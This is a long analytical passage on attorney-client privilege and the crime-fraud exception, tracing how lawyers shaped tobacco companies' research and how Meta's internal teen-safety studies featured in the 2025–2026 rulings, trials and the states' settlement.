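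The privilege protects legal advice and requests for it, but not facts. If the air-freshener chemist had sent the coughing figures to the company's lawyer and asked whether the box was legal, the company could withhold the letter but not the figures. A related rule protects "work product", which is material prepared for a lawsuit. That rule is more useful to a company that wants to hide research, because a lawyer can commission a study as preparation for a trial.

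### The tobacco companies' special projects

In the "Frank Statement" of 1954, the cigarette companies promised to support research into smoking and health under independent scientists. The body they set up, later called the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR), funded university scientists on the advice of an outside board. From about 1966 to 1990 it also paid for "special projects", which the companies' lawyers chose for their usefulness in lawsuits and congressional hearings. Mark Gehan examined the special projects for a Minnesota court and concluded in *Report of Special Master* that the lawyers had run them entirely.

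Little of the research was secret. The scientists could publish, and Gehan found no evidence that the companies had used special projects to suppress results. The companies withheld the discussions in which lawyers decided which projects to start, continue or drop. Those discussions were the best evidence of whether the companies had chosen research because they expected it to help them. Published papers carried only a note identifying the work as a CTR special project, and Gehan doubted that anyone outside the industry would realize that the independent board had not approved it.

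### *Haines v. Liggett*

Susan Haines, who administered the estate of Peter Rossi, a smoker of forty years, sued several cigarette companies in 1984 and later asked for their papers on the special projects. Her lawyer had learned of the projects when a former CTR research director mentioned them under cross-examination in another smoker's trial. The companies handed over more than 2,000 documents and withheld about 1,500. In May 1991 a magistrate judge ruled in a single sentence that the crime-fraud exception did not apply. A week later a special master, a lawyer the court had appointed to sort the withheld documents, reported that nearly all of them were privileged.

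In *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc*, trial judge H. Lee Sarokin (1992) overruled the magistrate after reading some of the papers himself. He quoted notes of a 1981 meeting of the companies' lawyers. One of them explained that if the CTR's scientific director liked a project, it became a CTR special project, and if not, a "lawyers' special project". The lawyer also said they had preferred to have lawyers handle some work because they feared having to disclose it to the Federal Trade Commission and "did not want it out in the open".

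Sarokin thought no evidence could be more damning. The notes are strong evidence that lawyers used privilege to keep research from a regulator. But Sarokin also described the practice as a way to shield damaging results. The passages he quoted do not show what any of the studies found, and a company might hide a useless study for the same reason as an alarming one.

Seven months later, in September 1992, a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, set aside Sarokin's ruling because he had relied on evidence from the other smoker's trial that the magistrate had never seen. In *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc*, Aldisert (1992), writing for the court, also criticized Sarokin for publishing extracts before the companies could appeal. The court then gave the case to another judge because Sarokin had opened his opinion by writing that the tobacco industry "may be the king of concealment and disinformation".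 Neither the appeals court nor anyone else in the case decided whether the companies had misused their lawyers. Haines's law firm asked to withdraw before the new judge had resolved the privilege claims.

### How a judge lifts the privilege

*Haines* is still useful for its account of the procedure. The company must first show that a document is privileged at all. After that, the crime-fraud exception works roughly as follows:

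1. The opponent, who has not seen the document, gives the judge other evidence. It must be enough for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the document may reveal a crime or fraud.
2. The judge may then read the document in private. The bar for this is low, because a judge's reading intrudes less on the privilege than disclosure to an opponent would.
3. The opponent must show that the client was committing or planning a crime or fraud when it consulted the lawyer, and that the lawyer's help furthered it.
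4. The company may answer with witnesses and argument.
5. If the exception applies, the company must hand over the document, but the judge should keep it sealed until the appeals are over.

The exception depends on the client's purpose, so it can apply even if the lawyer was innocent. It covers only future wrongdoing. It would not apply if the air-freshener company confessed to its lawyer that last year's boxes were misleading, but it would if the company asked for help in misleading people next year.

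Courts differ on how much the opponent must prove at the third step. The Third Circuit at first accepted evidence that would support a finding of fraud if the judge or jury believed it. The Legal Intelligencer (2012) reports that the court later admitted its definitions had been unhelpful and asked for a "reasonable basis" instead. In Minnesota, Gehan required the plaintiffs to show that fraud was more likely than not. Under the weaker tests, a judge can lift the privilege without finding that any fraud took place.

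Private reading by a judge is practical when there are few documents. *Definition and Application the Crime-Fraud Exception to A-C Privilege* (Berman, 2025) describes a 2025 case against the drug company Teva in which a federal judge in Kansas read 46 documents before ordering the company to disclose passages it had blacked out. In Minnesota, by contrast, the cigarette companies claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents.

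### The Minnesota rulings

The State of Minnesota and a health insurer, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, sued the cigarette companies in 1994. When Liggett settled in 1997, it gave up its privilege claims. The other companies objected to the release of about 2,400 of Liggett's documents, saying the companies had shared them as part of a joint defense. Gehan, the special master, agreed that Liggett could not waive the other companies' privilege. The plaintiffs therefore needed the crime-fraud exception to obtain those documents.

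At hearings in July 1997, Gehan considered evidence that lawyers had controlled the industry's science. In 1978 Sheldon Sommers, who chaired the CTR's scientific board, complained that he couldn't understand the legal advice he was getting. He suggested renaming the organization the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research". A year later Kendrick Wells, a Brown & Williamson lawyer, outlined a plan for scientific papers from the company's British affiliate to arrive under privilege, with no attempt to separate those that concerned litigation from the rest.

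By 1996 the CTR had given about $282 million to some 1,100 independent scientists, who had produced about 6,100 publications, some of which linked smoking to lung cancer and emphysema. Gehan accepted that this rebutted the claim that the grant program was a sham, although several cigarette company scientists had dismissed the program's work as useless. But in the special projects, he found nothing to suggest that the lawyers had ever wanted research that might turn out badly for the industry.

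Gehan concluded that lawyers' control of research fell within the exception, because the companies had failed to investigate their products individually while assuring the public that nobody had proved smoking caused disease. This was a broad reading of "fraud". Failing to do research is normally carelessness at most, and a company that admitted it had not investigated would deceive nobody. Gehan's reasoning is convincing only because the companies kept reassuring the public. He also wrote that what the companies knew about safety was a proper subject of discovery, which should not fail "because the research function was controlled by attorneys".

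The larger rulings came during the 1998 trial. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi et al., 1999) reports that R. J. Reynolds had claimed privilege over more than 19,000 documents about scientific research, roughly 40 percent of its claims. In the lists it had to give its opponents, the company described more than 6,800 documents with phrases as vague as "scientific research". According to the Minnesota Daily, Gehan sorted the disputed documents into a dozen categories and upheld the privilege for most of them, including those on children and advertising. The companies still had to hand over about 39,000 documents on 7 April 1998. Congress then subpoenaed these documents and put most of them online.

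Ciresi and his co-authors, who represented Minnesota, call the privilege claims an abuse. The figures only partly support that charge. The companies lost on about one document in six, far too many to explain as honest mistakes about borderline cases, but most of the 230,000 claims survived or were never tested.

### Four Meta documents

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. The papers Meta handed over included four sets of messages in which researchers discussed advice from the company's lawyers. The District's lawyers pointed out that the messages might be privileged, and Meta took them back. The District then asked Judge Yvonne Williams to order Meta to return them.

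Williams read all four in private and described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025. In the first two, researchers passed on advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. All four were dated between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced lawsuits on the same subject.

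The District also argued that Meta gave up its privilege in October 2021, when its head of global affairs denied in an interview that the company commissions research and then hides it. Williams rejected this argument because the interview revealed no legal advice. A company can therefore publicly deny hiding research and still withhold its lawyers' advice on the subject.

But she agreed with the District about the crime-fraud exception, which in her court also covers serious misconduct that undermines the legal system. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to "obfuscate its potential liability", but said in a footnote that she had not decided whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

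In January 2026 two California courts considered the same four documents and left their attorney-client privilege in place. The federal judge found that the first two discussed changes to the proposal for a study called MYST, but that the researchers did not make those changes. He found that the third discussed redesigning the study but not altering evidence. Meta's staff did change the slides discussed in the fourth. Berman (2026) explains in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* that the ruling depended on Meta still having the earlier versions, which meant that nobody had destroyed evidence. The judge ordered Meta to produce those versions and warned that his reasoning would fail if they did not exist.

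A state judge in Los Angeles reached the same result. He held that lawyers may advise a client on what to study, how to describe the research and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. Opponents may criticize the research decisions to a jury but may not see the legal advice behind them.

The California judges asked whether evidence had disappeared, while Williams asked whether the advice was meant to obscure Meta's liability. Business groups objected strongly to her test. In their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice argued that it would expose ordinary advice on reducing legal risk, such as telling employees not to present one person's speculation as the company's conclusion. They also complained that Williams had refused to consider further evidence after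 reading the documents, while the federal judge had read sworn statements from employees who denied destroying anything.

The groups have a point about ordinary legal advice. Suppose a lawyer had read Facebook's 2019 slide about "one in three teen girls" and told the researchers to write "one in three of those who already had body-image problems". That edit would have reduced the company's legal risk and made the slide more accurate, whereas deleting the slide would have hidden a result. A judge needs to see the text before and after an edit to tell which kind of advice the lawyer gave, and the federal judge ordered Meta to produce both versions.

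That remedy works less well for research that lawyers block. The company may have a proposal to hand over, but it has no results, and the reason for stopping may appear only in the privileged messages. Williams's approach would reveal the reason, but it might discourage companies from asking lawyers to check a draft.

Meta asked the District's highest court to overturn Williams's order before trial. The court refused in July 2026, holding that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the refusal does not mean that the appeal judges would have ruled as she did.

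State attorneys general and Meta had a similar dispute over lawyers' changes to a slide deck. In May 2026, federal magistrate judge Peter Kang ordered Meta to produce the original deck but kept the lawyers' messages privileged, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified about such edits in August 2026 at the states' trial against Meta in Oakland. Internal documents showed that company lawyers had changed a report on teen safety. Mosseri denied that this was a cover-up and said, "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything", according to KTVU's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (2026). His answer is evidence of his own intentions, but much weaker evidence of the lawyers' intentions. Comparing the two versions of the report would better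 show what information its readers had lost. The case settled before a jury could decide whether to believe him.

### Sattizahn's testimony on virtual reality

In September 2025, a month before Williams's ruling, two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the company's virtual-reality products. Sattizahn accused Meta's lawyers of controlling what researchers could study and write down. He said that his team's research in Germany found that children had received sexual demands in virtual reality, and that the company then told the team to erase the evidence.

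Meta denied the accusations, saying that selectively leaked documents had been used to create a false impression. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since 2022. On the German interviews, it cited privacy rules that require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

The privacy rules could explain why Meta deleted a recording, but not why the team couldn't keep a summary of the danger without names. The number of approved studies is also a partial answer, since it leaves out proposals that lawyers rejected or changed. Sattizahn received the instructions himself but knew of the children's experiences only from interviews, so his testimony is better evidence of how Meta treated its research than of how often children were harmed.

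### Project Mercury

Facebook's 2019 surveys asked people what they thought Instagram did to them. In Project Mercury, which dates from about the same time, the company's researchers used a stronger method: they worked with the survey firm Nielsen to have people stop using Facebook and then asked how they felt. This account of the project comes from a brief that plaintiffs' lawyers filed in the federal litigation in California. The brief became public in November 2025.

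According to the brief, people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta did not publish the result and canceled further work. Internally, the company said that negative news coverage of Facebook had influenced people's answers. At least one researcher disagreed and wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. When the brief became public, Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed.

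The objection about news coverage is serious. People know when they have given up Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. A week is also too short to reveal much about lasting effects. But a company with these concerns could have designed a better experiment, for example by measuring people's expectations beforehand or running it for longer, so stopping the research altogether is harder to defend as a scientific decision.

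Project Mercury is suggestive evidence of harm. It is much stronger evidence that Meta had notice, because the warning came from an experiment and not only from teenagers' opinions. The researcher's message also shows that someone at the company believed the result. Whether Meta misled anyone depends on its later statements. Facebook's August 2021 reply to two senators would look worse than evasive if the people who drafted it knew of Project Mercury. However, the experiment would directly answer the senators' question only if it covered teenagers.

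### Whether using research in court puts an end to it

Zuckerberg had a personal interest in warning that companies would learn not to study their own effects, but he apparently took the idea seriously, because he had already asked in a September 2021 email whether Facebook should change its approach to research.

The lawyers' advice from 2022 and 2023 is the best evidence that Meta's research changed after the leak. If Williams read the messages correctly, fear of litigation affected what Meta's researchers wrote and which studies they could run. Sattizahn's testimony supports this reading. But the same messages show that Meta was still studying teenagers more than a year after the leak. Meta earns its money from people's attention, so it has commercial reasons to keep studying them.

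The timing of Project Mercury also counts against the simple form of the argument. Meta dropped the project before Frances Haugen copied any documents, so the use of leaked research against the company cannot have been the reason.

The cigarette companies began avoiding research even longer before they were exposed. In 1968 Helmut Wakeham of Philip Morris described a "gentlemans agreement" between the companies not to do biological experiments on smoke in their own laboratories. A British scientist's memo records that Reynolds closed its biological section after the president of Philip Morris complained about it. In 1980 a Philip Morris research executive sent a colleague at Lorillard a list of subjects to avoid, which included attempts to "relate human disease to smoking". All this happened well before the Brown & Williamson papers became public, but smokers had been suing since 1954, so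 the companies already had reason to fear what their files might contain.

The effect on record-keeping is probably larger than the effect on research, because a company loses less by changing what it writes down than by changing what it studies. Lawyers openly recommend being careful about written records. The Chamber and NetChoice cited a guide for company lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*, and a legal manual that advises telling staff to stop writing memos about a dispute. Some of this advice makes documents more accurate, while some only leaves less for anyone to find.

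One of the law's three partial answers is a duty to test. The Minnesota trial judge held that the cigarette companies had to investigate the safety of their products and warn customers of what they found, so ignorance would not have excused them. He relied partly on standard jury instructions, under which a manufacturer must keep up with scientific knowledge in its field. That duty is weaker than a duty to run its own experiments, and courts cannot easily specify which experiments a company should have run. A regulator that required particular tests in advance would leave less room for argument.

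Another is the duty to preserve records once a company can foresee a lawsuit. It bars the company from shredding an existing study but does not require anyone to write one. Berman explains that federal judges may penalize a company for lost electronic files only if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them and nobody can restore or replace them.

The third is an adverse inference, which allows jurors to assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. In Minnesota, American Tobacco and its successor, Brown & Williamson, disobeyed an order to supply information about their research on smoking and health. The judge told the jury it could assume that this information "would have been unfavorable" to the companies. They settled before a verdict, so nobody knows how much the instruction would have mattered. Federal judges can now give such an instruction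 about lost electronic files only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

An adverse inference removes much of the benefit of destroying or withholding a study. It does very little when a company decides not to run a study, because there is no missing result for the jury to draw an inference about, and only a duty to test addresses that case.

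## The 2026 trials of Meta and Google

Two juries found against Meta within a day of each other in March 2026, one in New Mexico and the other in Los Angeles, where Google was also a defendant. In August a third jury, in Oakland, began hearing four states' claims that Meta had deceived the public, but the company settled eight days later.

Lawyers used similar internal documents in all three trials, but they had to prove different things with them because the legal claims differed. The government had to prove specific intent against the cigarette companies, while neither the New Mexico claim nor the main Los Angeles claims required it.

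### New Mexico

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 under the state's consumer-protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. The state accused Meta of making false or misleading statements about the safety of its platforms. It also accused the company of "unconscionable" practices, meaning it took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience.

The Act covers a misleading statement only if the company made it "knowingly". In *Stevenson v. Louis Dreyfus Corp.* (1991), the New Mexico Supreme Court held that a statement meets this standard if the speaker was aware that it was misleading, or would have been aware with reasonable diligence. An internal report could therefore help the state even if the executive who reassured the public never read it, because an executive exercising reasonable diligence would have read it.

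Jurors heard separate evidence on harm, knowledge and deception during a trial of nearly seven weeks, according to the news agency AP. The evidence of harm included sexual solicitations received by state agents, who had set up accounts posing as children and recorded how Meta responded. Educators also described schemes in which criminals blackmailed children with sexual images. To show what Meta knew, the state presented the company's correspondence and reports about child safety and called former employees. On deception, jurors had to consider whether specific statements by the executives Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri and Antigone Davis had misled users.

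The undercover accounts made this a sounder case than one built on internal papers alone. They showed that adults can approach children, so jurors did not have to infer the danger from an employee's concern. They are a poor measure of how often this happens to real children, since the agents decide how the accounts behave.

Meta's lawyers answered that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, but admitted that some gets through. Disclosure is a good defense to a charge of deception, but how good depends on how specific the disclosure was. "Some harmful content gets through" is true whether one child in a thousand sees it or one in five. A company that has measured the rate can still mislead parents by publishing only that vague statement.

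Kevin Huff, one of Meta's lawyers, also told jurors that the company invests in safety because it is both right and good for business. That may be true in general, but a company that believes it could still reject a particular safety measure that would reduce the time people spend on its apps.

On 24 March the jury found for the state on both accusations and set a penalty of $375 million, less than a fifth of what the state had asked for. A juror, Linda Payton, said the jury had chosen the maximum of $5,000 per violation but compromised on the number of teenagers affected. At that rate, the penalty represents 75,000 violations. Because the total depended on this compromise, it is a poor guide to how strong the jurors thought the evidence of knowledge was.

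Unlike Judge Kessler in the tobacco case, the jurors gave no written reasons, so the public does not know which memos influenced them. The verdict establishes that Meta made misleading statements with at least the degree of knowledge the Act requires, but not what any particular document meant.

Meta said it would appeal. In a second phase, scheduled for May, a judge would decide whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance (roughly, a widespread harm to the community) and whether the company should pay for programs to address it. Torrez said he would also ask the court to order changes to the apps. New Mexico did not join the settlement that most other states reached with Meta in August.

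### K.G.M. and the "tweens" memo

The Los Angeles trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to show how thousands of similar claims may fare. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old from Chico, California, is called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley in news reports. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), she started using Google's YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. She said she became depressed and developed body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance. Snap and TikTok, the other two defendants, settled before the trial.

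Kaley's lawyers claimed that the companies had designed their products negligently and failed to warn users of the danger. They blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. They focused on design because a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post.

That choice made memos about what kept children on the app more useful than memos about cruel comments, because keeping children on the app involved Meta's own decisions. Section 230 makes it hard to hold Meta responsible for what other users post.

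One such document contained the line "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Tweens are children aged about 9 to 12, and Instagram required users to be at least 13. In another memo, Meta's staff reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps.

The two memos are good evidence that people at Meta knew children below the age limit were using Instagram, and that at least some of them wanted to attract more. Meta could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect an 11-year-old user when its own staff were measuring how often 11-year-olds came back. The memos also suggest a motive for not warning parents. But neither memo shows that Instagram harmed anyone, or that anyone at Meta thought it did, since a company with a harmless product might write much the same about its customers.

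Kaley's lawyers needed other documents to prove that the companies knew about the danger itself. In his closing argument, Mark Lanier pointed to internal documents that he said showed top officials at Meta and Google knew their products were harming young people.

When Lanier questioned Zuckerberg about the documents, Zuckerberg said that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. If people were not having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" The question does not answer a claim of addiction, although it is sensible for most products. People addicted to a product, such as cigarettes, keep using it even when it makes them unhappy.

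The companies' main defense focused on Kaley's life. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and the defense stressed that her own therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. This evidence bears on whether the apps harmed her, not on what the companies knew. It was serious evidence, especially the absence of social media from the therapist's records, which were made for treatment and not for a lawsuit.

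However, the jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her difficulties, not whether the apps were the only or main cause. They could therefore accept all the companies' evidence about her home and still find against them.

The companies also insisted that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. The verdict does not resolve that dispute, because the jurors decided only what had probably happened to one woman. Researchers would need much more evidence to reach a conclusion about teenagers in general.

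On 25 March the jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It also found that each company knew of the danger to minors. She did not have to prove that they knew, because under California law a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a danger it should have known about.

The jury added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $0.9 million against Google. These are small sums for either company, but section 3294 of the California Civil Code allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which the plaintiff must prove by the stronger standard of clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. When the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed the misconduct or approved it.

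If the jurors followed those rules, they concluded that someone senior at each company had consciously disregarded a danger or done something equally bad. They did not just add up what scattered employees knew. The award is therefore better evidence of knowledge than the compensation is. The jurors need not have found fraud, since malice was enough.

The two memos about children came from Meta and prove nothing about what Google knew, so the finding against Google had to rest on other evidence. Google said the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site". That could be a good argument that YouTube's effects differ from Instagram's, but it is less relevant to autoplay, which a streaming service can also have.

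Meta and Google asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside. The judge refused on 9 June and also denied them a new trial, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), so a higher court may still change the result.

### The states' case in Oakland

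California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey were among the states that sued Meta in October 2023, after an investigation that followed the leak of Instagram's research. Their consumer-protection claims went to trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026. The trial also covered 29 states' claims under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), as The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) explains.

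The day before the trial opened, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, summarized the case in a press release, *Ahead of Opening Statements, Attorney General Bonta Lays Out Case Against Meta* (2026). Its subheading stated that Meta had designed a dangerous product, "knew it to be dangerous, and lied about how dangerous it was". The press release supports the first of these three accusations rather weakly. It describes excessive time online as "associated with" depression, anxiety and eating disorders, but this association could also arise because unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

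The states did not need to prove everything in that sentence to win on deception. California's False Advertising Law, one of the laws they relied on, covers misleading statements that a company knew or should have known were misleading. If Meta exaggerated how well a safety tool worked, it could have broken that law even if Instagram had never made any teenager depressed.

COPPA required a different kind of knowledge, because it applies only to online services that are directed to children under 13 or whose operators actually know that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. In June the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ruled that if COPPA applied, Meta had not met the law's requirements for parental notice and consent. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that she left for trial the dispute over what Meta knew about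 its users under 13.

The value of the "tweens" memo depends on the claim. It helped Kaley because it showed that Meta could have foreseen a user of her age. It would help a state prove deception only if it contradicted a public statement, such as an assurance that Meta did not want children under 13 on Instagram. Under COPPA, the memo about 11-year-olds would be more useful than the slogan about tweens, because counting how often 11-year-olds return presumably requires identifying some of them. Even so, it might not show that Meta knew the age of any particular child whose data it collected.

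### Cherry-picking and the "Take a Break" evidence

In Oakland, Meta's counsel accused the states of cherry-picking documents. The company had made the same complaint about journalists in 2021, with some justification.

Meta's complaint that the internal documents were chosen selectively needs more support in court. Meta has the complete files, so it can identify the missing documents and call the people who wrote them. The hearsay rule may exclude its own reassuring memos, but its employees can testify about the same research. If Meta produces nothing that changes what the selected documents suggest, jurors have reason to discount the complaint.

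The strength of the reply also depends on the accusation. Selective quotation can badly distort the evidence for a claim that Instagram is harmful overall, because that claim depends on weighing good results against bad. It matters less for a claim about one specific statement. If an executive promotes a safety tool and an internal test shows that few teenagers use it, a survey in which teenagers praise Instagram does not help Meta. The company would need another test with a better result, or evidence that the executive had not seen the first one.

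Some of the evidence concerned "Take a Break", an Instagram tool that reminds people to stop scrolling. *Meta Platforms to pay up to USD18 billion* (Cutler, 2026) reports that Mosseri admitted on the stand that he had promoted newly launched safety tools for teenagers without disclosing their low adoption rates in early tests.

Suppose 5 percent of the teenagers in a test turn on a reminder, and 90 percent of those keep it on. A company could truthfully announce that nine out of ten teenagers who tried the tool kept using it, but only 4.5 percent of all the teenagers in the test would be using it. A parent who saw the announcement would probably think the share was much higher.

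If Mosseri knew the adoption rates when he praised the tools, his admission links private knowledge to a public statement more closely than anything in the 2019 slides, because the same man would have had the figures and made the claim, as with Joseph Cullman of Philip Morris in 1971. But his admission that he did not disclose the rates doesn't by itself prove that he meant to mislead anyone, since companies often announce new features before many people use them.

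Other witnesses testified that Meta knew the tools were ineffective, or even that they were "designed to fail". Low adoption alone does not prove that Meta designed them to fail, because teenagers may not want an app to tell them to stop, even if its designers meant well. The states would need evidence about the design decisions, such as a rejected version that more teenagers had used.

The states' witnesses included a former Meta data scientist and Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had worked on child safety. Béjar testified that Meta consistently put profits ahead of safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. If users step away, he said, Meta is "not going to make any money" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

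Béjar's testimony carries more weight than an anonymous slide because he knew Meta from the inside and its lawyers could cross-examine him. But it is mainly evidence of the company's priorities and motive. A company can care too much about profit without lying, and Béjar's view of Meta's incentives does not show what Mosseri believed when he praised a particular tool. William Farone's testimony in the tobacco case was more useful for proving knowledge because he could describe what his colleagues believed.

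The Oakland case settled before the jury could reach a verdict. Mosseri took the stand late on 25 August, and the parties announced the settlement the next day. The trial had been due to last through October, and Zuckerberg had not yet testified. Meta therefore never finished answering the charge that it had deceived the public, or arguing that the states had quoted its papers selectively.

### How much Meta agreed to pay

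News reports put the settlement at $17 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. The figures differ because some include Texas, and because Meta will owe almost a third of the money only if its competitors accept similar rules.

| What the total covers | Guaranteed | Depends on competitors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | $12.2 billion | $5.0 billion | $17.2 billion |
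| Meta's own count, including Texas | $12.7 billion | $5.3 billion | about $18 billion |

The first row is the sum of the payment schedules attached to the agreement, as calculated in PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Several attorneys general announced slightly lower figures of $12.1 billion guaranteed and $17.1 billion in total. The second row is from Meta (2026). JURIST reports that Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, which accounts for most of the difference.

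The guaranteed $12.2 billion consists of $11.66 billion in ten installments, $75 million for the states' legal costs, and about $459 million to resolve complaints that Facebook had shared users' private information with third parties. Headlines included the $459 million in the total, although it is unrelated to teenagers' mental health.

Meta announced that it would pay the rest only if YouTube and TikTok each adopt a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, overnight blocks and age checks, and each pay a matching amount. Under the agreement, the payment also depends on Snap accepting the limits on teenagers' use. Only competitors with annual profits above $10 billion have to match the payment, which presumably explains why Meta left Snap out of its announcement. If the conditions are not met within ten years, Meta keeps the money.

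Gioino (2026), in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'*, contrasts this with the cigarette companies' 1998 settlement with the states. That agreement reduced the companies' payments if they lost business to competitors who had not signed. Meta's payments increase if its competitors sign, so about $5 billion for the states depends on whether YouTube, TikTok and Snap do so.

### What the settlement did not decide

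Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, announced his state's share of the settlement money and said that Meta had "intentionally deceived the public" for years. Meta denied the states' allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and the judge entered the settlement as a court order on 26 August without deciding whether the allegations were true.

In June she refused to end the case before trial, holding only that the two sides had a genuine dispute for a jury to settle. She did not make a finding of deception in that ruling either.

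Meta may have settled to keep damaging evidence from a jury, or it may have thought that it would probably win and still preferred not to take the risk. Even a payment of this size is consistent with either explanation. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure that legal experts thought unlikely, if not impossible. But even a 1 percent chance of that penalty would have an expected cost of $14 billion, which is more than the guaranteed part of the settlement.

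Later plaintiffs can make little use of the settlement in court. Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars lawyers from using a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid. Lawyers for a teenager or a school district therefore can't cite the $12 billion Meta paid the states as proof of what the company knew. They can still offer the internal papers as evidence, and the agreement leaves their clients' claims intact.

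The agreement may reduce the need for future leaks and lawsuits. It requires an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents, except privileged ones. Meta must also show pop-up notices that interrupt teenagers after long periods on its apps, and give the auditor data on how well the notices work. If teenagers mostly ignored them, the states would learn this from the auditor instead of from a witness several years later. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that a court order will prohibit Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features.

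Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, although JURIST reports that there will be public summaries. Meta also agreed to share data with an independent research foundation if users consent. This partly addresses outside scientists' old complaint that they could not study data the companies withheld, but teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse.

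### Tennessee and the cases that ended early

Tennessee's own case against Meta went to trial in July. Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti accused the company of hiding its research findings on teenagers' mental health. The state told jurors that employees had seen the findings but the public "warning never came", according to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*.

Internal documents were central to the case, according to *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media* (Hall, 2026), but witnesses also gave notable evidence. A former executive who had overseen "responsible innovation" at Meta testified that Zuckerberg dismissed her concerns about filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. If she was right, Zuckerberg had personally been warned of a possible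 harm to teenagers. But she also said that Meta's employees generally meant well about safety, which is evidence against a deliberate scheme to deceive.

Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a current Meta safety executive said she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use". Her refusal to rule it out is weak evidence of what Meta knew, because admitting that something is possible is not the same as knowing that it happens. Her choice of words also raises the problem that Judge Kessler faced over "addiction". A company can deny that its users are addicted and still know that many of them can't stop, so a better question would be what Meta had told the public about how hard it is to stop using its apps.

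Meta's first defense witness, the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm, testified that protecting children also protects profits (Law360, *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*). Huff had made the same argument in New Mexico. Tennessee then joined the August settlement, so its case ended without a verdict on whether Meta had hidden anything.

Other cases ended before trial. In May, Meta settled with a Kentucky school district that wanted social media companies to pay for the costs of students' mental-health problems. YouTube, Snap and TikTok had already settled, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026). Sacha Haworth, who runs the campaign group Tech Oversight, argued in a 2026 press release that the companies were "running away" from their own test cases because of the evidence against them. They may have been, but defendants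 also settle to avoid expense, publicity and the risk of an unpredictable jury.

Meta came closest to a win in July, when a Florida teenager dropped his case days before trial. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* that YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him, leaving Meta as the only defendant. The case ended without a jury or judge finding that Meta was unaware of a danger or had told the truth. The plaintiff may have thought his case against Meta was weak, or that he had already recovered enough from the settlements.

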